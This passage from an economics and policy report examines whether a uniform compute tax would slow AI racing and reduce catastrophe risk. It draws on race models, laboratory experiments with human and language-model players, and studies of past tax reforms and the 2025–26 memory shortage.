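The third claim concerns a leader that is better at turning compute into performance. In the example, the leader's *B* is twice the laggard's, and whichever developer gets the discount pays half price. If every developer can cause a disaster, giving the discount to the laggard is safer when θ is low, and giving it to the leader is safer when θ is high enough. If only the winner can cause one, giving it to the leader is safer whenever θ is above −1.

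A discount for the leader widens its lead, which eases the pressure on the leader but encourages the laggard to cut corners. When θ is low, both developers are willing to invest in safety, so a lot of safety is lost if the laggard cuts corners. When θ is high, neither invests much in safety, and easing the pressure on the leader does more good. The laggard's behaviour also matters less if the laggard can cause a disaster only by winning.

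Giving no discount may be the safest choice. In the example, this is best when θ is very high, because cheaper compute then increases performance at the expense of safety. At moderately high values of θ, a discount for only the leader is best.

### What this implies for a laggard short of cash

A developer whose shadow cost of cash is $1 acts as if compute cost twice as much, because each dollar it spends must bring in at least $2. Its unconstrained rival is then in much the same position as a developer that can buy compute at half price.

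The 25 percent uniform tax raised the price of compute for both the leader and the earlier laggard, which had the leader's returns but a fifth of its money. It also shrank the leader's implied discount from 55 percent to 50 percent, so a uniform tax should not be treated as a discount for the leader. Before the tax, the leader paid $1 billion per unit, while the laggard had a shadow cost of $1.24 on each dollar spent and acted as if a unit cost $2.24 billion. After the tax, the leader paid $1.25 billion, while the laggard's shadow cost fell to $1.00 and it acted as if a unit cost $2.50 billion.

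In that example, compute brought in income without a contest. In the Jensen model with θ equal to α/β, the tax wouldn't change the shadow cost. The shadow cost would rise if the tax led investors to withdraw from the laggard. The tax would resemble a discount for the leader only in that case. The third claim suggests that the effect on safety would depend on θ and on whether a losing developer can cause a disaster.

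Even this comparison is an inference, because Jensen and colleagues modelled discounts, not budget limits. Unlike a tax, a discount makes the leader's own safety work cheaper. The developers in their model also can't enter or fully leave the race, so the model doesn't cover what happens if a tax drives the laggard out.

The laggard may also care more about safety than the leader. Jensen and colleagues found that if only the winner can cause a disaster, and one developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, a discount does more good if it goes to the more worried developer. When their beliefs are closer, it often does more good if it goes to the less worried developer, who reacts more recklessly to falling behind. Jensen concludes that changing prices alone doesn't seem "especially promising", and that discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably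 work much better.

### How fast competing labs would go

Developers in Jensen and colleagues' model act only once, so the model can't show how long a race lasts. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models identical AI labs month by month. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab's compute doubles every six months. Each lab puts 5 percent of its compute into safety, chooses a fixed share for research into stronger models, and uses the rest to serve customers.

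Training stronger models and keeping powerful ones in use both risk catastrophe. Safety knowledge builds up over time and makes every later stage less dangerous, so going slower can reduce total risk even though the race takes longer. At the usual rate of safety research, the knowledge gained in a year cuts later danger by almost two thirds.

Gan adds up the monthly risks into a cumulative hazard *H*, which makes the chance of catastrophe 1 − e^(−*H*). Three labs racing at full speed have an *H* of 1.39, or a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. One more month of delay by all three would reduce *H* by 0.083, but none of them slows down, because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates and slowing would lower its chance of winning a commercial prize. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would slow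 them until another month of delay reduced *H* by only 0.0025.

| | Compute used for research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

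The common rule is close to a halt in research. Extra labs speed up the race because each lab counts a smaller part of the total danger and has more rivals to take the prize from. By this calculation, a tax that drove one of three labs out of the race would reduce the risk from 75 percent to 53 percent. That may be too optimistic, since it assumes the departing lab is as strong as the others, and the exit of a weak lab that had fallen behind would probably do less to ease the pressure to race.

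Gan also assumes that the total danger at a given speed is the same however many labs there are. If each lab instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, having more labs can make each one slow down, but the total risk still rises with every lab added as the number grows from one to five.

### When only one lab slows down

Gan also calculated what happens if one of the three labs holds back and the other two respond.

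| Research share of the restrained lab | Research share of its rivals | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three hold back equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

The rivals slow down only partially. In each case, restraint by one lab reduces risk less than a third as much as the same restraint by all three.

In the table, even an almost complete halt by one lab leaves the risk of catastrophe at 57 percent, so a tax that slows only a cash-constrained lab would probably do little for safety. A realistic tax would slow the lab much less. If a 25 percent tax left one lab with a fifth less research compute throughout the race, that lab would finish in 19.3 months instead of 18, because in Gan's calibration a lab's research speed grows only with the square root of its compute. Its chance of winning the prize would fall from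 33 percent to 31 percent. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 74 percent, or to about 72 percent if all three labs lost a fifth of their research compute.

These figures assume that the lab accepts the loss of research compute. If it followed the incentives in Gan's model, it wouldn't slow down. In that model, serving customers adds nothing to a lab's payoff, so a lab that lost a fifth of its compute would raise its research share from 50 to 62.5 percent and do as much research as before. A real lab that did this would lose revenue, which a cash-constrained one can hardly afford.

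How much compute a developer could move depends on how much now serves customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, and about half of OpenAI's and 60 percent of Anthropic's in 2025. The assumed research and development share of 50 percent is plausible, though possibly too low for some labs.

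A laggard may also lose less progress than one would expect from its compute bill, because it learns from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models two countries, where the follower is six months behind and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the follower lost a fifth of its compute and its research responded as the leader's does, its own research would slow by about 11 percent, but its overall progress would at first slow by only about 2 percent.

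In this two-country model, limiting only the leader's monthly risk can raise the world's chance of a catastrophe, even though it lowers the leader's own chance of causing one, because the follower can catch up when both have very powerful systems. In the model with three identical labs, by contrast, total risk fell in every case of one-sided restraint that Gan reports.

### How much depends on assumed inputs

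The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of policy proposals that gives them "for the sake of example" and stresses that both the speed and the danger are uncertain. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half of their compute into research, then set the value of a head start so that they would choose that share. The model therefore can't show whether labs would race this fast.

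If a head start is half as valuable, the labs put only 8 percent of their compute into research and the race takes 29 months. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent and Gan refits the model to match, a common rule reduces the risk to about 4 percent, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, no value of a head start makes labs choose a 50 percent research share. Surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although Gan argues that the risk in a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates.

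How rivals respond when one lab slows down also depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, a small cut by one makes the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps whether it wins or loses, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan assumed the prize was exactly three times that amount, so a small cut initially has no effect on rivals. With a smaller prize, a mild tax on one lab could make the others race slightly faster.

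## Laboratory experiments on racing from ahead and from behind

Race models assume a reason for being careful and derive how a lead changes a developer's choices. Experiments can show what people do when ahead or behind, though only for small stakes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) built a game to resemble an AI race and recruited people online to play it in pairs.

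### The game

Each player represented a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more points straight away:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2. Players who tied got 50 points each.

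A winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback at the end of the race and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had played Unsafe in three rounds out of nine had a 20 percent chance of a setback. Losers faced no such risk, however often they had played Unsafe.

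A small lead was enough to win. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, a player who chooses Unsafe once and Safe the rest of the time beats an opponent who always chooses Safe by half a step. The winner runs a risk of less than 7 percent and can expect about 103 points. If both players always choose Safe, they get 59 each.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and expected people's risk attitudes, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how they played. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, participants in both risk groups chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time.

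Fernández Domingos and Han later added the 10 percent group, which chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. But the groups differed in nationality as well as risk. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group and 43 percent of the 90 percent group. The regressions that adjust for nationality and other characteristics show no significant difference between the three groups.

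### What players did when they were ahead

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted. They ran regressions on 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs to estimate how the odds of choosing Unsafe depended on the lead and on both players' last moves.

Players responded to their rival's moves, and this was the clearest pattern. When the players were level and a player's own last move was Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002).

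The effect of the lead was less clear. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead lowered the log-odds of choosing Unsafe by 0.296 (p = 0.048). A player with a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe when level would have a 43 percent chance when one step ahead. This regression controls for the player's first-round choice. Without that control, the estimated reduction is 0.238 and is not statistically significant (p = 0.113).

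The effect also depended on the player's own last move. Adding up the published coefficients gives the change in log-odds for each step of lead in all four situations:

| Last moves | Without first-round choice | With first-round choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.238 | −0.296 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.037 | −0.078 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.210 | +0.170 |
| Both Unsafe | +0.249 | +0.205 |

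Being ahead was associated with more caution among players who had just played Safe and less among those who had just played Unsafe. When the rival had just played Safe, this difference between the two groups was significant (0.466, p = 0.011, with first-round choice included). Fernández Domingos and Han don't report whether each of the lower three rows differs significantly from zero. Their estimate of a single effect across all situations was slightly positive but not significant at the 5 percent level (0.106 without first-round choice and 0.065 with it). Their summary, that being ahead reduces Unsafe play, therefore fits only some situations.

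These results are only weak evidence that a lead makes people careful. The one significant estimate of the lead's effect barely passes the 5 percent threshold, and it comes from a search through several possible patterns. A different regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, estimates the effect after both players chose Safe at −0.286 (p = 0.064).

A more basic problem is that the experiment did not assign leads. A player could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than their rival, and a lead of one step took two extra Unsafe moves. Players who liked playing Unsafe were therefore more likely to lead, which could hide a real tendency to choose Unsafe less often once ahead. Controlling for the first-round choice, which partly captures this preference, does make the estimated effect of a lead more negative.

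Under the same rule, every outright winner must have made more Unsafe moves than the person they beat, which explains why winners played Unsafe more often on average than losers. The comparison confirms that speed won races, but it can't show how being ahead affected winners' behavior.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model of a population in which people copy successful strategies. It reproduces the differences between the risk groups fairly well. The model has four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that start with a fixed move and then copy the rival's last move. None of them responds to the size of the lead, so the model's fit is not evidence of whether leads matter.

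### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, August 2026) tested seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the same two-player game. Each model played against itself, and the study compared 60 records of play per model with 340 from the human experiment.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54 percent.

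People differed from one another much more than repeated runs of the same model usually did. Pham and colleagues sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play, and the human players showed all eleven. Every record from Claude Opus 5 fell into two of them. The model chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent, whereas the rate among people fell only from 64 to 56 percent.

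The models also differed from people in what seemed to drive their choices. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each population's next move from the last moves, the lead, the maximum risk and the round number. For people, the rival's last move carried 48 percent of the predictive weight and the lead 14 percent. For GPT-5-nano, the figures were 4 percent and 44 percent. For GPT-5.4-nano, the rival's last move carried only 7 percent, even though the model's average was close to the human one.

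In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when in last place, which matches the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But when the prompt described the company's executive as keen on risk, the order reversed, to 63 percent when leading and 50 percent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reflects the selection problem described above, in which a model that often plays Unsafe is often in the lead. The description of the executive had a much larger effect than position. Changing it from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by between 51 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

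It's also unclear how well the models could track the game. Pham and colleagues ran their main comprehension test on another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules but only 22 percent of questions about how a move would change the state of the race. The seven models may have done better, but a sensible-looking move doesn't prove that a model had correctly worked out whether it was ahead. Their play is therefore a poor substitute for evidence about people, and an even poorer one for evidence about companies.

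### Free speed and private risk

Neither AI race game includes a price for compute, a budget or a tax. Unsafe moves are faster and also earn the player more in every round, so a player never lacks the money to speed up. The games therefore can't show how a cash-constrained developer would respond to a higher price.

In both games, also, only the winner can suffer a setback, and it doesn't affect the rival. A player who is too far behind to catch up therefore has no reason to choose Safe, since Unsafe earns more points and carries no risk for a loser. Some players who were behind may have chosen Unsafe just for the extra points, while leaders had a prize to protect. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster harms everyone, so a player who is behind has a reason to be careful even if they expect to lose.

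### Head starts and unequal budgets

Experimenters can avoid the selection problem by giving some players a head start. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, did this in a laboratory race to make a discovery, in which two players chose how much to invest in research each round. Players invested most when they were tied, less when they were ahead and least when they were behind. Those who started behind were also less likely to win.

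When speed costs money, a gap seems to make both the leader and the follower race less hard. This differs from the usual worry that the follower will become desperate, but Kassab and Xie's players could not save money by being careless. A follower who invests less may still cut corners on safety.

Other experiments gave the two sides different amounts of money. In *‘Doggedness’ or ‘disengagement’?*, Hargreaves Heap, Ramalingam and colleagues (2015) studied contests between teams of three students, with 366 participants in all. In each of 20 rounds, each student received an allowance of tokens and decided how many to contribute to the team. A team's chance of winning a 120-token prize equalled its share of the two teams' total contributions. The students knew how large an allowance the members of the other team received.

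The four versions of the contest divided the same total differently, and each had 11 pairs of teams. The last column is this report's own calculation from the average contributions.

| Tokens per member, poorer and richer team | Share contributed by poorer team | Share contributed by richer team | Poorer team's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 58% | 58% | 50% |
| 45 and 55 | 60% | 57% | 46% |
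| 40 and 60 | 73% | 60% | 45% |
| 20 and 80 | 53% | 52% | 20% |

When the teams had 40 and 60, the poorer team made up for part of its disadvantage by contributing a larger share of what it had than the richer team did. If both had contributed the same share, the poorer team's chance of winning would have been 40 percent. When the teams had 20 and 80, the poorer team no longer contributed a larger share.

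The richer team also seemed to lose interest when the allowances were 20 and 80. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues compared it with teams that had the same allowance but no opponent, and found no significant difference in contributions. When allowances were equal, competition had raised contributions in the last five rounds. The richer teams contributed about a quarter more in those rounds than the teams without an opponent (107 tokens compared with 86), but with only 11 pairs, the test could easily miss a real effect of that size. The evidence that the poorer team tried harder at 40 and 60 is also modest. The effect is significant in a regression on individual contributions, but only marginally significant in a comparison of team averages.

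Standard theory didn't predict these results. Baik et al. note that budgets shouldn't affect how hard risk-neutral players compete in a contest. In Hargreaves Heap and colleagues' design, theory predicted that each team would contribute 20 tokens in every version, and even the poorest team had 60. The poorer teams therefore weren't cash-constrained in the sense that matters for a compute tax, unlike the laggard in the budget-limited contests discussed earlier. Even without the prize, each token contributed returned half a token to every member of the team.

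The experiment is most relevant to a tax that changes the developers' relative budgets, for instance by driving away a laggard's investors. If the laggard falls only slightly behind in funding, it may put a larger share of its money into the race. If it falls far behind, both developers may compete less hard. A uniform tax that cut what each budget could buy by the same percentage would leave the developers as unequal as before, and the experiment didn't test such a cut.

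How a laggard reacts may also depend on why it is behind. Fallucchi, Ramalingam and colleagues (2021) compared two-player contests in which the players had unequal resources, abilities or possible outcomes. Total effort was highest when abilities were unequal, and disadvantaged players responded very aggressively only in that case. If AI developers behave the same way, a laggard with weaker algorithms would compete harder than one that merely has less money.

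## What past tax changes and cost shocks did to cash-constrained firms

Economists have studied tax reforms that changed costs for thousands of firms at once, comparing how firms with and without ready cash reacted. These firms had more at stake than players in laboratory contests, who compete for only a few pounds. None of the reforms taxed compute, but several applied the same rule to both groups of firms.

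In the simple theory, a laggard on a fixed budget has a compute demand elasticity of 1 and an unconstrained leader has a higher one, so a uniform tax narrows the ratio of the leader's compute to the laggard's. If constrained firms react more strongly than unconstrained ones, the tax may widen that ratio instead.

### Deducting equipment sooner

When a US company buys equipment, it normally deducts the cost from its taxable profit over several years. Bonus depreciation lets it deduct a large part straight away. *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior* (Zwick and Mahon, 2017) gives the example of a firm that buys $1 million of computers and pays tax at 35 percent. On the normal schedule, the firm deducts $200,000 in the first year and saves $70,000 in tax. With a 50 percent bonus, it deducts $600,000 that year and saves $210,000. Its later deductions are smaller and the total stays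 the same, so at a discount rate of 7 percent, getting the savings earlier is worth only about $20,000, or 2 percent of the price.

Congress allowed bonus depreciation of 30 and then 50 percent between 2001 and 2004, and brought it back in 2008. The bonus was worth more to firms buying long-lived equipment, such as telephone lines, because they would otherwise have waited longer for their deductions. Zwick and Mahon therefore used the tax returns of more than 120,000 firms to compare industries that buy long-lived equipment with those that buy short-lived equipment. They estimate that the bonus raised eligible investment by 10.4 percent between 2001 and 2004 and by 16.9 percent between 2008 and 2010.

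The study had no direct measure of whether a firm was short of cash, so it used three rough signs. The table shows how much investment rose when the present value of a firm's deductions rose by one cent per dollar invested.

| Sign of a cash constraint | Firms with the sign | Comparison firms | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sales | 6.3% | 3.2% | 0.03 |
| No recent dividend | 6.0% | 3.7% | 0.08 |
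| Little cash for its size | 7.2% | 2.8% | Below 0.001 |

Firms also responded only if they saved tax immediately. A firm making a loss can keep its deductions for later years but saves nothing today, and Zwick and Mahon found no measurable response among such firms. They found the same pattern with a separate rule that lets smaller firms deduct equipment in full up to a limit. Many taxable firms spent almost exactly the limit, while loss-making firms did not cluster there. The difference appeared even among firms within $50,000 of breaking even, so it doesn't just reflect the poor prospects of firms with large losses.

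A shortage of cash is not the only possible explanation. Some firms buy equipment in occasional large batches, and a modest incentive may prompt them to buy now. Zwick and Mahon found some support for this, since firms that were unlikely to invest in an ordinary year responded more. Managers may also dislike paying tax today. But a cash shortage fits the finding that firms paid for the extra equipment partly by borrowing more and paying fewer dividends. In a model by the economist Chen that reproduces the difference between small and large firms, small firms invest the tax they save and large ones pay it out to shareholders.

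The small firms in this study are much smaller than AI developers. Half the sample was smaller than the smallest company in the standard database of US public companies. The largest 5 percent of firms made more than 60 percent of the investment, and their response was 2.3 percent, compared with an average of 3.7 percent. The result on cash is more useful here, because Zwick and Mahon compared each firm's cash with that of similarly sized firms.

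The incentive was once a temporary stimulus, but Congress permanently restored the 100 percent deduction in 2025, according to the Tax Policy Center's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* (2025). Chodorow-Reich, Zidar and Zwick (2024) estimate in *Lessons from the Biggest Business Tax Cut in US History* that the 2017 tax law, which combined faster deductions with a lower tax rate, raised tangible corporate investment by about 11 percent. That figure covers cash-constrained and unconstrained firms together.

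### Deducting research later

The US government made the opposite change to research and development (R&D) in 2022. Companies had previously deducted R&D costs at once, but the new rule required them to spread domestic costs over six tax years, with only 10 percent deductible in the first. In *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D*, Cowx, Lester and Nessa (2025) calculate the effect on a firm that spends $304 million on R&D, the average in their sample. Its first-year tax saving falls from $63.8 million to $6.4 million, but the present value of all its savings falls only to $53 million.

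This change raised costs, so it resembles a compute tax more closely than bonus depreciation does. Cowx and colleagues compared companies whose financial year ended in December 2022, which the rule already covered, with companies whose year ended between September and November, which it did not yet cover. Covered companies' tax payments rose by about 10 percentage points as a share of pre-tax income. Their R&D fell by 0.6 percent of assets, or about 4.5 percent of its usual level. Among companies that had disclosed an effect on their accounts, the estimate was the same size but not statistically significant.

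Constrained firms generally made deeper cuts relative to their size. Cowx and colleagues used five measures of constraint: small size, youth, negative cash flow from operations, and two published indexes, one based on size and age. Constrained firms cut R&D significantly on four of the measures, and by significantly more than unconstrained firms on three. Firms with negative cash flow cut R&D by 14 percent of its usual level, and firms that the size and age index classed as constrained cut it by 26 percent.

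Unconstrained firms largely kept up their R&D but cut share buybacks by about 1 percent of assets and, on some measures, cut capital spending. Across all the covered companies, capital spending fell by 18.5 percent. For an AI developer that owns its chips and data centres, capital spending includes compute, so a rich developer could protect its research staff and still buy less compute.

The fall in capital spending also raises the possibility that some of the "unconstrained" firms were short of cash. The rule didn't make buildings or machines more expensive, so a firm with unlimited access to money had no obvious reason to buy fewer of them.

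Many companies had expected Congress to repeal the rule before it took effect. A surprise tax bill is hardest on a firm without reserves, so the first-year cuts may overstate how constrained firms would react to a tax they had planned for. The constrained firms were also tiny by AI standards. Those identified by the size and age index cut R&D by an average of $5 million each, which implies average assets of less than $80 million. The estimated first-year R&D cut by the most research-intensive firms also changed between drafts, from $12.2 billion in Cowx, Lester and Nessa (2024) to $18.0 billion in the 2025 version.

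The partial reversal in 2025 allows another test of whether a shortage of cash caused the cuts. Companies can again deduct domestic research immediately, but they must still spread the cost of foreign research over 15 years, according to the Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank. If a cash shortage was the cause, constrained firms with domestic laboratories should now increase their R&D the most, and similar firms with laboratories abroad should not.

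### Why a change in timing hits constrained firms harder

These results look like a contradiction of the fixed-budget theory, but the theory predicts them once we allow for when firms pay. Suppose a firm has *M* dollars and can't raise more, and each dollar it spends reduces this year's tax bill by *s* dollars. The most it can spend is

*X* = *M* / (1 − *s*).

The constrained firm can buy $1 million of computers with $930,000 on the normal schedule, because the $70,000 it saves in tax covers the rest. With the 50 percent bonus, it saves 21 cents in tax per dollar spent and can buy almost $1.18 million, or 18 percent more. An unconstrained firm responds to the cost after all current and future tax savings, which the bonus lowers by only 3 percent. With an elasticity of 2, it buys 6 percent more. The constrained firm's response is therefore about three times as large, even though its elasticity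 with respect to the cash price is 1.

The table applies the same reasoning to the research rule and to a 25 percent compute tax. It assumes that developers pay the tax when they buy compute and can't deduct it from their profits, which depends on how a government writes the tax.

| Change | Cash cost in the first year | Cost over time | Firm on a fixed budget | Unconstrained firm, elasticity 2 |
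|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent bonus depreciation | −15% | −3% | +18% | +6% |
| Research write-off rule | +24% | +4.5% | −19% | −8% |
| 25 percent compute tax | +25% | +25% | −20% | −36% |

The research rule predicts a cut of 19 percent for constrained firms, which falls between the 14 and 26 percent that Cowx and colleagues measured. The prediction is less accurate for unconstrained firms, which kept up their R&D even though an elasticity of 2 implies a cut of 8 percent. Dismissing researchers is expensive and a year is a short time to do it, so these firms may have had more to cut later. But if the leader's demand for compute were as unresponsive to price as these firms' demand for research, a compute tax would widen its lead after all, because even a laggard with an elasticity of 1 would cut back more.

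Treating the measured responses as price elasticities would be a mistake. Zwick and Mahon's average estimate corresponds to a price elasticity of 7.2, which scales proportionally to about 14 for firms with little cash and 5 for firms with plenty. Under the earlier rule for the ratio, a 25 percent tax would then turn a five-to-one lead into one of about thirty-five to one, which is implausible for a real tax. The elasticities are so large because they are a big reaction to cash divided by a small change in long-run cost.

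Zwick and Mahon compare bonus depreciation to a government loan, because the firm gets money early and gives it up later through smaller deductions. By the same logic, the research rule forced firms to lend to the government. If a firm's R&D spending stays constant, its yearly deductions return to their old level in the sixth year, and the rule stops reducing its yearly cash flow. With a compute tax, the firm never gets the money back and pays again with every purchase.

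Fast growth makes the research rule more like a permanent tax. Suppose a developer doubles its research spending every year. Most of its past costs are small compared with this year's, so even after six years its deductions equal only 29 percent of its current spending. At a 21 percent tax rate, it pays about 15 cents more tax per dollar of research than if it could deduct the full cost immediately.

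A developer with no taxable profit gets no immediate benefit from a faster deduction, but it still has to pay a tax on its compute purchases. The research rule could also create a tax bill for a firm that was losing money. For example, a developer with $10 billion of revenue, $12 billion of domestic research costs and no other expenses would have reported a loss and owed nothing before 2022. Under the rule, it could deduct only $1.2 billion in the first year, which left $8.8 billion of taxable profit and a bill of about $1.8 billion, ignoring tax credits and past losses.

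A compute tax could still make a constrained developer's elasticity exceed 1 if it also shrank the developer's budget. Zwick and Mahon found extra borrowing, which suggests that firms' budgets change with their cash.

### A permanent price cut in China

A better test of the theory needs a lasting change in price, such as the one China made in 2004. Until then, Chinese manufacturers could not reclaim the 17 percent value-added tax (VAT) they paid on equipment, so the tax worked much like a uniform tax on buying machines. That year, the government let firms in six broad industries in three northeastern provinces reclaim it.

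Zhang, Chen and He (2017), in *The Effect of Investment Tax Incentives*, compared eligible and ineligible industries, inside and outside the northeast, before and after the change. Investment by eligible firms rose by about 28 percent, which implies an elasticity of 1.84. They measured constraint by cash flow relative to fixed assets, and only firms with high cash flow invested significantly more. This is the opposite of the American pattern. It fits the fixed-budget theory in one respect, because unconstrained firms reacted more to a lasting change in price. But the theory also predicts that a firm on a fixed budget would use the 17 percent it no longer paid in tax to buy 17 percent more equipment, and firms with low cash flow showed no significant increase.

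The way the government paid refunds may explain why. In any year, a firm could reclaim VAT on equipment only up to the increase in its total VAT bill from the previous year, and had to carry the rest forward. By Zhang and colleagues' rough calculation, 61 percent of eligible northeastern firms hit this limit. These firms still had to pay the full taxed price when they bought a machine, so even this permanent tax cut involved a delay, which hurts firms with little cash.

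Low cash flow is also a doubtful sign of constraint in this setting. Chinese state-owned firms had low cash flow but easier access to bank loans, and they responded almost as strongly as private firms. Zhang and colleagues class the smaller firms in their sample as less constrained because those firms tended to have more cash flow for their size, whereas Zwick and Mahon treat small size as a sign of constraint. Small firms responded more in both countries, so the two teams interpret the same result in opposite ways.

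Later data suggest the opposite. In *How Do Tax Incentives Affect Investment and Productivity?*, Liu and Mao (2019) found that the reform raised investment by 38.4 percent and that the effect tended to be stronger for constrained firms. They used records from 2005 to 2012, which cover the reform's nationwide extension in 2009. Smaller and privately owned firms also responded more, according to *China's 2009 VAT Reform Viewed from a Decade on*, a summary of their work. From 2009, firms could claim refunds up to their entire VAT bill for the year. Faster refunds would help firms with little cash the most, which could explain why the two studies differ, although neither was designed to test this.

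*Industrial Policy in China* (Cai and Harrison, 2018) found that the 2004 tax change had no effect on investment rates. Firms put more of the same total investment into machinery and employed fewer people. Zhang and colleagues reply that the sample included only firms with records in 1998, 2003 and 2007, that these firms were probably very large, and that large firms hardly responded in Zhang and colleagues' data either. If so, the null result is a reason for caution in applying any of these estimates to giant AI developers.

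Studies of faster deductions in China also disagree. Fan and Liu (2020), in *Tax Compliance and Investment Incentives*, studied a 2014 policy much like bonus depreciation and found stronger effects for firms that were larger, had more cash or had better access to finance. They attribute this to tax compliance, since the effect was larger where enforcement was stricter. *Cash on the Table?* (2021) found that accelerated depreciation had no effect on investment in China and that, in one large province, firms failed to claim it on more than 80 percent of eligible purchases. These two studies are better evidence about unclaimed benefits than about how firms would react to a compute tax, which they would owe without having to understand or claim anything.

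Carbon prices resemble a compute tax more closely than any change in deductions does, because a firm pays for each tonne it emits, every year, and never gets the money back. Comparing firms that receive different numbers of free permits can separate the effect of the price from the effect of the cash bill. Suppose a firm emits 100 tonnes at $50 a tonne. It owes $5,000 without free permits and $1,000 with 80 of them, but either way it saves $50 by emitting one tonne less. If constrained firms cut output more when they must buy all their permits, the size of the bill affects them as well as the price.

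### The memory shortage of 2025–26

AI developers have recently faced a cost increase of their own. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that contract prices for conventional DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, rose by about 90 percent between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and kept rising in the second quarter. The three main suppliers had moved most of their production to server memory and high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind built into AI chips. Memory now makes up about 40 to 50 percent of the cost of an AI chip's components.

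We can roughly convert this into a tax. If the price of high-bandwidth memory had also risen by 90 percent and other component prices had stayed the same, total component costs would have risen by 23 to 31 percent. Chips sell for much more than their components cost. If components made up 30 percent of the selling price and the chipmaker passed on only its extra cost, buyers would pay 7 to 9 percent more. A 90 percent rise in memory prices could therefore raise developers' costs by less than a 25 percent compute tax would.

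It is harder to tell how much the shortage raised rental prices. Matsuoka reports that Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 200,000 AI chips, from xAI and SpaceX for about $1.25 billion a month. That comes to no more than about $8.60 per chip per hour. But this is a single contract, and there is no earlier price for the same chips to compare it with.

The shortage did not affect all buyers equally. Developers with long contracts or stocks of older chips avoided some of the price increase, whatever their finances. A large buyer may also get priority in the queue without getting a good price. Matsuoka cites reports that Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, accounts for up to 40 percent of the world's DRAM output, and describes it as the largest concentration of memory bought at or near peak prices.

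Matsuoka also calculates how far the shortage favours companies that already own chips. In his model, moving a petabyte of data through memory, a measure of the work done in running AI models, costs a new buyer $0.174 in 2026, 3.2 times the $0.054 it costs an owner of older, paid-off chips. Most of the difference doesn't come from the shortage, since a new buyer in 2029 still pays more than three times as much in the scenario where memory prices return to normal from 2028. The comparison counts the purchase price of new chips but not of old ones, and it ignores the rent that owners give up by using their chips themselves. The owners are also not always the leading developers. Meta and xAI have both moved into renting out compute, and Anthropic rents compute.

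Even complete records of prices and purchases would be hard to interpret, because AI developers' own demand helped to cause the shortage. If the leader decides to build more data centres, prices and its purchases rise together, which could make the leader look indifferent to price. When supply is fixed, any chips a constrained developer gives up also go to another buyer, possibly the leader. By contrast, if a tax were imposed in such a market, sellers would have to absorb it to sell all their chips, and neither developer would need to cut back.

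Memory prices alone don't show whether smaller developers cut back more than large ones. To test this fairly, researchers could compare developers whose supply contracts happened to expire during the memory shortage with developers whose contracts had years left, and check whether expiry reduced purchases more among cash-constrained developers.

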